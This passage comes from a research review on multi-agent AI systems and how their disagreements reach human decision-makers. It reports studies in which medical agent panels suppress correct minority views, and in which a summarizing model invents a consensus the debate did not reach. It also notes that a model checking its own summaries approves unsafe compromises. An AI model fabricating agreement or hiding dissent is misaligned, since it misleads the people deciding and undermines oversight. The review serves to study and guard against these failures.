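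Exchanging messages caused most of the loss, at least in the case that Wan and colleagues checked. On news issues, agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds without contact, and 68% when they all read one another's messages. The remaining facts were more general than the lost ones. In GPT-5's assessment, they would give a misleading picture of 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news issues.

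A fact missing from the last round is still in the transcript, so a patient reader can recover it. Someone who sees only the closing statements or a merged report is more likely to miss it.

The experiment also included agents instructed to be stubborn. Their positions stayed much further apart than those of the other agents, but they preserved hardly any more of the facts. A developer can therefore keep two agents disagreeing to the end and still lose the evidence that might settle the argument.

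On news issues, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. The mixed group probably did better mainly because Gemini and Qwen lose fewer facts than GPT. Groups made up only of Gemini kept about 63%, and groups made up only of Qwen kept about 71%.

### False consensus in medical systems

The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which examined six systems that imitate a meeting of hospital specialists. Agents play roles such as radiologist or surgeon, and the system then combines their views. An AI auditor checked 14,400 runs on medical questions for ten kinds of failure.

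In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views at some point instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the system accepted a view because of the agent's title. In one such case, two specialist agents agreed about a pelvic scan, but the system adopted the radiologist agent's different answer without checking it against the image.

A correct minority view lost to a wrong majority in 5% of all cases. That figure understates the problem, because most cases had no correct minority to suppress. In discussions that went to a second or third round, the rate was 17% to 19% at the steps where the system combined views or made a decision. In one example, a radiology agent identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two other agents called them normal and the system adopted their view.

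Agreement on an answer could also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three agents chose the same option for a cancer question but used incompatible rules for staging the disease, and the summarizing agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the three matching answers would not have known that at least two of the arguments were wrong.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures that the auditor had flagged and rejected 48. Among 200 unflagged instances, they found only 6 failures that it had missed. Even so, the examples show why counting matching answers can't replace examining the reasons behind them.

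### Three checks for a designer

A designer can preserve the information in a split by collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. The system should keep those answers and their reasons available after the discussion. If five agents start out split three to two and end unanimous, the person needs to know about the original split and whether the two agents switched for a good reason, such as a new document, or only because they were outnumbered.

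An organisation can measure shared errors if it has past cases with known outcomes. The designer runs each model on them separately, records which cases it gets wrong and applies the formula for effective votes. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 cases. Kohli advises caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of models, as it was for all four nine-model panels above. The designer can also use these records to check whether the panel is right more often when it agrees than when it splits, since a split on a new case is a warning only if that is true.

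A library director won't have records of 200 past kiosk plans. Without them, it is safer to count several agreeing models as one or two opinions, especially if they all read the same documents.

Finally, a designer can test whether an objection adds evidence. The critic reviews recommendations already known to be good or bad, and the designer counts how often it objects to each kind, as in the example of the 100 plans. If it objects equally often to both, only the content of its objections can help.

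An objection to a single decision carries real information when it contains a fact, source or calculation that was missing from the original case and would change it. Zhu and colleagues give clinicians similar advice: a later agent offers real assurance only if it goes back to the source material and adds evidence, identifies missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. For example, "The pilot branch reached 55%, not 80%" is specific to the plan, and the director can check it in the pilot report, whereas "The savings estimate may be optimistic" would apply to almost any plan.

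## Do opposed agents help people develop and rethink open-ended work?

Nobody can mark a research proposal, a product design or a strategic plan right or wrong, so researchers look at other things, such as how much people revise their work. In the studies so far, people who worked with agents that argued or took different roles usually revised more or explored more directions. There is much less evidence that disagreement between the agents improved the work, and almost none that it led people to change the question they were trying to answer.

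### What researchers measure instead

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | Ideas or passages that the person adds, changes or deletes | A plan can change a lot without improving |
| Critical-thinking behaviour | Messages in which the person questions evidence, weighs a risk or asks for alternatives | The person may ask good questions and ignore the answers |
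| Range of ideas | The number of separate topics or options | Many of the options may be poor |
| Adopted suggestions | The share of the agents' suggestions that the person uses | People may accept bad suggestions as readily as good ones |
| Blind ratings | Scores from judges who don't know which system the person used | Judges may reward polish |
| Self-report | The person's own view of the work and of how much they rethought it | Enjoyment or effort may raise the score |

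Suppose the library director makes a dozen edits to the kiosk plan after reading the critic's objections. Counting the edits wouldn't show whether they corrected the savings figure or removed a sound part of the plan because the critic wrote persuasively.

Blind ratings of the finished work come closest to testing judgement, if the judges know the subject. But a rating doesn't show whether the person chose well or just copied good text from the agents. A more direct test would be to give people a draft with planted flaws, then count how many flaws they removed and how many sound parts they kept. None of the studies below reports both counts, which would serve much the same purpose as RAIR and RSR.

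### People revise more, but why?

*Perspectra* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an online forum in which agents play researchers from different fields. Each agent has its own profile and collection of papers, and it labels each post as raising an issue or as making, supporting, rebutting or questioning a claim. The user can bring chosen experts into a discussion, start new threads, ask what an expert would say if it disagreed, and see the whole argument on a map.

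Eighteen student and postdoctoral researchers each spent 30 minutes developing a short proposal with the forum and 30 minutes developing one with an ordinary group chat. The chat's agents could search the literature too, but they didn't use the five moves.

| | Forum | Group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of revisions | 5.35 | 2.19 |
| Share of revisions made to the Motivation section | 33.1% | 4.3% |
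| User messages about method | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| User messages exploring an alternative | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| User messages criticising an idea | 10.9% | 9.5% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues sorted the messages by type of critical thinking, the share that involved evaluation was 14.7 percentage points higher in the forum than in the chat, and the share that involved inference was 8.2 points higher. In the chat, people more often looked for information or left the reasoning to the agents. One participant asked the agents to draft the proposal.

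The message percentages are based on very little data. They are consistent with a total of about 64 messages under each system, so 12.5% and 1.6% probably represent eight messages and one message. Two or three talkative participants could account for that difference.

The experiment also can't show whether disagreement produced the gains, because the chat lacked the threads, the map and the choice of experts as well as the argument moves. In the paper's subtitle, Liu and colleagues credit choosing the experts. Participants rated replying in the forum as the most valuable feature, at 5.76 out of 7. Liu and colleagues also told everyone to use each feature at least once, which alone would produce more activity in the system with more features.

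Participants' comments suggest that disagreement mattered. Six valued the extra criticism, and one said they learned nothing new from agents that kept agreeing. People's own messages were hardly more critical, but that isn't strong evidence against opposition, since Nemeth's sincere dissenter also led people to think of more solutions. Researchers could test whether disagreement mattered by removing only the rebuttals and questions and leaving the rest of the forum unchanged.

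Han and Martelaro came closer to isolating opposition. They had 45 design students redesign a city website on which residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, the students spent about 15 minutes in one of three ways:

- Some simply reviewed their own work.
- Some read written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people whom the design affects, and applied the steps themselves.
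- Some faced an AI agent whose instructions contained those same steps. It posted four objections to the student's design, each from the point of view of a particular stakeholder. The student marked which were useful and where more pressure would help, and the agent posted four more.

Han and Martelaro gave the agent an adversarial tone, because the professional designers they had interviewed said that constructive conflict needs bite.

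Students in both conflict groups reported more rethinking and made more improvements to their proposals than those who only reviewed their work. Much of the benefit therefore came from thinking about conflict, which a page of instructions alone can prompt. Students who faced the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those who read the instructions.

The discarded ideas are the more interesting result. Any chatty assistant can get people to add ideas, but someone who drops an idea has usually judged it and found it wanting. The students also knew that an AI had written the objections, and they don't seem to have dug in as Nemeth's participants did against a devil's advocate. (Nobody compared the agent with a sincere human critic, so it could still be the weaker of the two.)

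No group received eight friendly suggestions from an agent, so the extra turnover of ideas may come from getting specific comments on one's own design, whether or not those comments are hostile.

### Is the finished work any better?

In *Perspectra*, GPT-5 rated the first and final versions of each proposal on a seven-point scale. Proposals written with the forum improved more than those written with the chat in clarity (0.87 points compared with 0.39) and feasibility (0.56 compared with 0.23). The overall gain was 0.90 points with the forum and 0.66 with the chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two researchers largely agreed with GPT-5's ratings of ten proposals, but these were the five highest-scoring and the five lowest-scoring, where agreement is easiest. *Perspectra* doesn't claim that the forum produces objectively better proposals.

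People's opinions of their own work are a poor measure of its quality. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with MultiColleagues, a system in which agents with different jobs, such as user researcher and market analyst, discuss a problem with the user. Both used GPT-4o. Twenty people brainstormed about a problem of their choice with each system. They rated the quality and novelty of their results at 5.95 out of 7 with MultiColleagues and 4.97 with ChatGPT. GPT-5 then scored the conversations for originality, and the averages did not differ significantly, at 3.78 out of 5 for MultiColleagues and 3.59 for ChatGPT.

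Quan and colleagues didn't check GPT-5's scores against human ratings, so the scores may not reflect something that the participants noticed. But people may also think more highly of ideas they have put effort into. Participants wrote about 105 words on average with MultiColleagues and 51 with ChatGPT, and they spent three minutes longer with MultiColleagues. One participant compared ChatGPT's long first answer to a presentation that you simply read.

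The extra writing also explains some of the apparent gain in range. Quan and colleagues counted nouns to measure how many concepts people introduced, and found 2.05 a minute with MultiColleagues and 1.26 with ChatGPT. But people also typed faster with MultiColleagues, at 8.12 words a minute versus 5.12. That works out to about one noun in every four words with both systems, so this measure shows only that people wrote more.

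MultiColleagues tests variety more than opposition, because its agents had different jobs but no rival answers to defend. One participant said that each new agent added "another island" without filling in the existing territory.

*CritiqueCrew* provides better evidence that separate roles, opposed or not, improve the work. Its separate experts led to better interface designs than its single all-round expert did. The definition of quality included expert ratings, but also the number of issues covered, which the researchers expected specialised roles to increase.

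### What does it mean when designers adopt the advice?

*An Adversarial Dual-Agent Critical Framework for Intelligent Evaluation and Optimization* (Han and Zhong, 2026) presents a system for interface designers in which the agents do disagree. One agent looks for ways to improve the user's experience, and the other checks cost, technical feasibility and compliance with standards. They review a design separately. If their conclusions conflict, they challenge each other and revise their advice until they reach a compromise. An adjustable weight favours the experience agent early in a project and the feasibility agent later. The designer gets a single list of suggestions, each with a priority and a note on how the agents resolved any conflict.

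In a test with 32 designers and user researchers, participants adopted 78% of the agents' suggestions, compared with 52% for a standard checklist and 61% for simulated reviews by two senior designers. People who used the agents also reported a lower workload (42 compared with 58 on a standard questionnaire). Han and Zhong report that experts who didn't know which system had produced a design saw more improvement with the agents, but give no figures.

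A high adoption rate doesn't show that people judged the suggestions well. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them good, and a designer adopts 78. A careful designer might adopt 76 good ones and 2 bad ones, while one who can't tell good suggestions from bad would adopt about 62 good ones and 16 bad ones.

The comparison also gives the agents an advantage. A generic checklist contains many points that don't apply to a given design, whereas the agents respond to the design they are given. The simulated reviews left the designer to reconcile two experts' views, which the agents had already done in their list. That may be why the list was easier to use, but weighing a better experience against a higher cost is a large part of a designer's judgement. Han and Zhong didn't test one agent working alone to produce a tidy list, so we can't tell from their results whether the argument between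 the agents added anything.

### Did anyone change the question?

Researchers can count signs of people generating and criticising options, but reframing is harder to detect. These studies mostly counted ideas and edits.

The best hint of rethinking comes from the Motivation section of the *Perspectra* proposals, where people explain why a question is worth asking. Participants edited this section far more often when they used the forum. But they can edit the motivation without changing the question. One participant started with how people experience working with a team of robots instead of one, and made the same question more precise by adding details such as efficiency, emotional comfort and whether the robots have specialised roles.

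Another participant's proposal, for a study of negotiation, comes closer to reframing because its criteria for success changed. After the agents discussed different negotiating strategies and the need for more measures, the participant decided that the process of negotiating mattered in itself, and added measures of the time and number of turns it takes for someone to concede. This is only one case, though, and Liu and colleagues don't trace the change to a rebuttal.

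Han and Martelaro wanted their agent to help designers rethink their goals entirely, but they recorded only whether ideas were added, edited or deleted. If a student concluded that residents were unhappy about slow repairs rather than the website, the counts would show a few deletions and additions. The brief also asked for a redesigned website, which left little room to conclude that the city needed something else.

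One of Quan and colleagues' measures can even fall when someone reframes a problem. To measure how widely people explored, they divided the number of subtopics in each person's messages by the number of main topics. The result was 6.45 with MultiColleagues and 3.50 with ChatGPT. Suppose someone has raised 3 main topics with 12 subtopics, a score of 4. Adding a fourth main topic with a single subtopic lowers the score to 13/4, or 3.25. The library director's move from kiosks to opening hours would lower the score in the same way, even if it was the director's most useful idea.

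In a fair test, people would write down their question and their criteria before and after working with the agents. Judges who didn't know which system each person had used could then decide whether the question had changed, and whether the new one fitted the evidence better. The second judgement is essential, because an agent that constantly proposes new questions could keep people from finishing anything.

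### People ask for a challenge but trust agreement

Even a well-designed challenge may fail if people don't trust it. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a global technology company in 2024. During the interview, each person discussed a real work problem with GPT-4 agents that played a designer, an engineer and a machine-learning researcher. The agents had instructions to build on one another's answers, so they seldom disagreed.

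Participants found the agents useful and trusted them, especially when the answers matched solutions they were already considering. When a suggestion was new to them, they wanted a source or an explanation. But they also wanted the tool to challenge them, which they valued in colleagues. One participant worried that hearing only similar views validated their ideas without giving them insight.

These wishes conflict, because someone who mainly trusts the answers they expected will discount the objections they asked for. Adding sources to each objection might help, but it is not a complete remedy, since citations made wrong advice more persuasive to the physicians in Chanda's study.

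Nearly every participant also spent more than half of the conversation with a single agent, either because of the problem they had brought or because the system kept choosing that agent to speak, so a system with three perspectives can still work much like one adviser. Another participant feared the opposite problem, that agents that reinforced one another would be hard to resist for someone too busy to check what the agents wrote.

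The interviews show what people say they want, and no participant faced an agent that really opposed them. Participants did describe a risk that the experiments don't address. They worried that they would talk to their colleagues less, and that those colleagues would feel less valued and no longer see the work take shape. A compliance manager explained that asking others for their views on a contract also made them more likely to follow it later. Having an agent raise a legal department's likely objections would not win that department's support.

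Several participants preferred to use the agents to prepare for conversations with people. One software developer imagined testing a security plan on the agents before a tough review meeting. Similarly, the library director could use a critic to find weak points in the kiosk plan before meeting the branch managers, who know their visitors and will have to make any plan work.

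## How should opposing views be presented to the person who decides?

Once the agents have made their arguments, a designer has to choose what the person reads, in what order, and what they must do before moving on. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments with a single AI adviser, so applying it to opposed agents takes some guesswork.

### Should the person answer first?

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people and compared them with designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. One of the three designs made them answer before they saw the suggestion,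 another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| People picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, people repeated the AI's mistake 48% of the time, down from 64%. Their accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised their accuracy across all meals by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1 point, so people must have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right.

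The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. Answering first has advantages, though. An organisation needs a first answer to calculate RAIR or RSR, and Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less once they had written one down. But experts may become too attached to their first answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which radiologists who answered first used the AI's advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

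Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than an immediate suggestion (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but not more difficult. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

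### Should the system recommend anything?

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

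Miller proposes that decision aids should let people choose which options to examine and give them evidence for and against each, because a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Opposed agents come close to this, but each gives only the evidence for its own side. Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore the options and is accountable for the result.

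Le and colleagues built such a system for estimating whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It scores each fact about the house with a formula called the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(fact, if the option is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 15% of the others. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is positive, so excellent construction supports "high". If 5% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are over 80 years old, the ratio is 1/4, so that age counts equally strongly against "high". The system can add these logarithms to get a total for each price. This treats the facts as independent, so two facts that usually occur together are counted twice, much like two models with correlated errors.

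In their experiment, 302 people each judged 12 houses.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's choice, with the choice hidden | Evidence for and against every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on every price took no longer than those who got a recommendation, and their Brier scores were slightly better (0.27 compared with 0.29). But the researchers had chosen houses on which the AI was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the AI. Replacing the recommendation with evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and with right ones by 6.6. Even if everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction had chosen the right price, this change would improve accuracy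 only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. Some people will have switched to the other wrong price, so the real limit is lower.

This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that a highly accurate AI helped most when it simply recommended an answer. They suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when it is confident about a case and set out the evidence when it isn't, but they didn't test this.

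Hiding the AI's recommendation may not do much to stop people following it, either. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) also used house prices, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 41% of cases if they could see it, and in 39% if they saw only the evidence for and against each price. People seem to have inferred the AI's answer from the evidence.

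Even when accuracy stays the same, a recommendation can change which mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They measured how much evidence people required before saying yes:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person spots, F is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher c means a stricter standard for reporting a theme. For example, someone who spots 50% of real themes and wrongly reports 10% of absent ones has a c of 0.64. If c falls by 0.34 and the person's ability to tell real themes from absent ones stays the same, they spot 63% and wrongly report 17%.

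Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for those who got only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. This last group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

The lower standard, which Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias, isn't always harmful. People began with a very strict standard, so some may have needed a push towards saying yes. The difference between 0.19 and 0.09 is also small, so the bare recommendation may not really have lowered the standard more than the evidence did. A lower standard clearly matters when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when an investigator names a suspect.

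People with little time may need the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for the emergency treatment of injured children. Health workers made better decisions with information and a recommendation than with no AI, whereas information alone brought no significant improvement. (The two kinds of support didn't differ significantly from each other.)

Evidence can mislead people whichever display a designer chooses. In a follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. The remedy is to make evidence easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. In five studies with 731 people, an AI suggested the way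 out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to check than solving the maze would be. They made no difference on easy mazes. A critic's objection to the kiosk plan should therefore link to the page of the pilot report that gives the 55% figure, so that the director can check it in seconds.

### Should a moderator merge the views?

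A single agreed report is easier to read than a transcript, but the agreement may be invented. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee of AI agents that had to divide a fixed budget. Another model then wrote up the result, with instructions to find a consensus. A third model checked each sentence against the record of the debate and calculated

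provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

In debates with severe conflict, first drafts scored 0.29 on average. The system sent unsupported sentences back for correction, which raised the average to 0.62. If a draft still scored below 0.95 after three attempts, the system withheld it and instead issued a "divergence report" with the unresolved claims and conflicting sources.

Thirty-three people, mostly students and graduates, then compared a fluent compromise with the system's own report in two cases. In one case, the agents had deadlocked, and the system reported this openly. Trust in that case averaged 2.45 out of 5 for the compromise and 3.27 for the report of deadlock, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the other case, trust was about equal. Two-thirds of respondents found the compromise more fluent and diplomatic, but three-quarters judged the report of deadlock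 more faithful to the evidence.

Trust is not a measure of accuracy, and the respondents didn't have to divide the budget themselves, so nobody knows whether the report of deadlock would have led to better choices. They could also read the debate itself. A manager who receives only the summary is much less likely to notice that the compromise is invented.

A divergence report can mislead too. The system issued one in 75% of debates with severe conflict, but also in 60% of those with little conflict. It issues one whenever the writing model fails to produce a supported summary, which can happen even if the agents mostly agree. A designer should therefore use different messages for "the agents disagree" and "the summary failed its check". The choice of checking model also matters. When Masłowski and Chudziak used the same model to write and to check, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6%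 of the time.

These results support showing the disagreement to the person who decides, but a count of votes is not enough. The people Tsuchiya and Baba studied gained nothing from advisers who split three to two. A useful summary gives the point on which the agents disagree and the evidence that could settle it.

### Should the critic examine the AI's reasoning or the person's own?

So far the person has been judging the agents' arguments. Tian and colleagues reversed this by having an AI look for weaknesses in the person's argument. Participants estimated a house's price band, selected the facts that supported their answer, and said how confident they were. The AI then calculated how likely the person's answer would be if only those facts were known, and how much that would change if it added or removed one fact:

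change = P(answer | chosen facts + one more) − P(answer | chosen facts)

Suppose someone chooses "high" for a house's price because of its living area and kitchen. Based on those two facts, the AI gives "high" a probability of 0.60. Adding the house's age lowers the probability to 0.45, so the AI raises age as something the person has overlooked. It also looks for facts the person chose that weaken the case for "high", and for a strong argument for a different price. It never shows its own prediction. For each possible weakness, the person estimates how much their confidence would change, then sees the AI's figure and one based on past sales.

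Compared with an ordinary recommendation, this method reduced overreliance from 67% to 54% but raised underreliance from 20% to 28%. For every 10 houses, if the AI is right on 8, people follow about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions but reject about 0.63 more right ones. The group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people with no AI.

Participants also found the method more tiring. They rated its mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for a recommendation, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer said they would have preferred the recommendation. Overreliance fell mainly among people who knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. These subgroups were small, but people plausibly need some knowledge to use detailed criticism of their reasoning.

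In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler method with 21 people choosing investment funds. Participants wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and GPT-4o inserted comments in bold into their text. The comments raised risks and overlaps but were meant to avoid recommending particular funds. Each person also used a second assistant that recommended funds at the click of a button.

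| | Comments on the person's plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

Results varied widely between participants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small advantage in spreading investments across countries may be due to chance. The interviews are more informative. Participants who were still forming a plan found the comments useful, while those with a finished plan tended to defend it. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy".

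This complicates the advice that the person deciding should answer first. A director will find it easier to abandon a one-sentence answer than a three-page case for kiosks, which they will want to defend. It would make sense to ask for a short provisional answer and criticise that, although neither study varied the length of the first answer.

Neither study compared criticism of the person's reasoning with equally good criticism of the AI's. Until a study does, a designer might have the critic criticize whichever of the two is wrong more often. In Tian's experiment the AI was right 80% of the time, so there was little to gain from making people rely on it less.

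### Should the person have to respond to each objection?

The most encouraging result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a study in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and each then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented theory, one proposed irrelevant data, one misread what the results would mean, and one recommended a structure unsuited to a proposal. The researchers assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to also write a reason for each decision. One student in the second group didn't finish.

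| | Accept or reject | Accept or reject, with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

On average, students made the right decision on about 4.6 of the eight suggestions when they gave no reasons and 5.8 when they wrote reasons. Most remedies for overreliance also cause people to reject more good advice, but there was no sign of that here. If the result holds up, it would be worth requiring written reasons even when most of the AI's suggestions are good.

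The reasons were often poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. One in six students who gave reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with almost one in three of those who gave none. Among students who did not accept everything, the typical student took about five minutes with written reasons and two without.

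The extra time may have helped more than the writing. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait worked about as well as the other forcing designs, and Tao and colleagues did not test a group that only waited. The students were also judging suggestions for their own work, not objections from one agent to another's plan. Still, asking a director to accept or reject each objection and say why is a small change to most systems.

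In 2025, Drosos and colleagues studied a less demanding approach, the provocation, which is a short critique displayed beside an AI's suggestion. The students in Tao's study had to deal with every suggestion, so their results don't show whether people would benefit from critiques they could skip.

### A sample page for the library director

The director works through the page below from top to bottom to choose between kiosks in six branches and evening staff. No one has tested these elements together, and each one adds to the director's work. Writing replies to the objections has the best evidence behind it, so it is the task to keep if the director has time for only one.

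| What the director sees | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "Which option do you favour so far, and why? Answer in one sentence." | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy (Buçinca and colleagues). The one-sentence limit is untested. |
| "Kiosks. For: they save $165,000 a year. Against: one pilot branch may not be typical." "Evening staff. For: 212 of 310 complaints concern opening hours. Against: $252,000 every year." | Evidence on every option reduced overreliance and increased underreliance (Le and colleagues). |
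| No recommendation | This suits a system with no record on such plans. A reliable AI did better by recommending (Ma and colleagues). |
| A link from each figure to the page it comes from | Explanations that made checking easier reduced overreliance in mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues). Links to agents' sources are untested, and citations made wrong advice more persuasive to Chanda's physicians. |
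| "Not settled: how many people would come after 6 p.m.? A trial evening in two branches would give a first estimate." | People trusted an open report of deadlock more than an invented compromise (Masłowski and Chudziak). The effect on decisions is untested. |
| "You favour kiosks because they save money. How sure would you be if only 40% of loans went through them?" | Questions about people's own reasoning reduced overreliance but increased underreliance and effort (Tian and colleagues). |
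| An objection, only if the critic has found a source for it | Untested. Córdova's agent also spoke only when it judged that a message would help, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of staying silent. |
| "Do you accept this objection? Give your reason." | Written reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions but not of sound ones (Tao and colleagues). Their use with agents' objections is untested. |
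| "What is your decision, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | After Carro's debates, confident answers were right more often. If several people share the decision, each should fill in the page alone, because majority votes helped there and group discussion didn't. |
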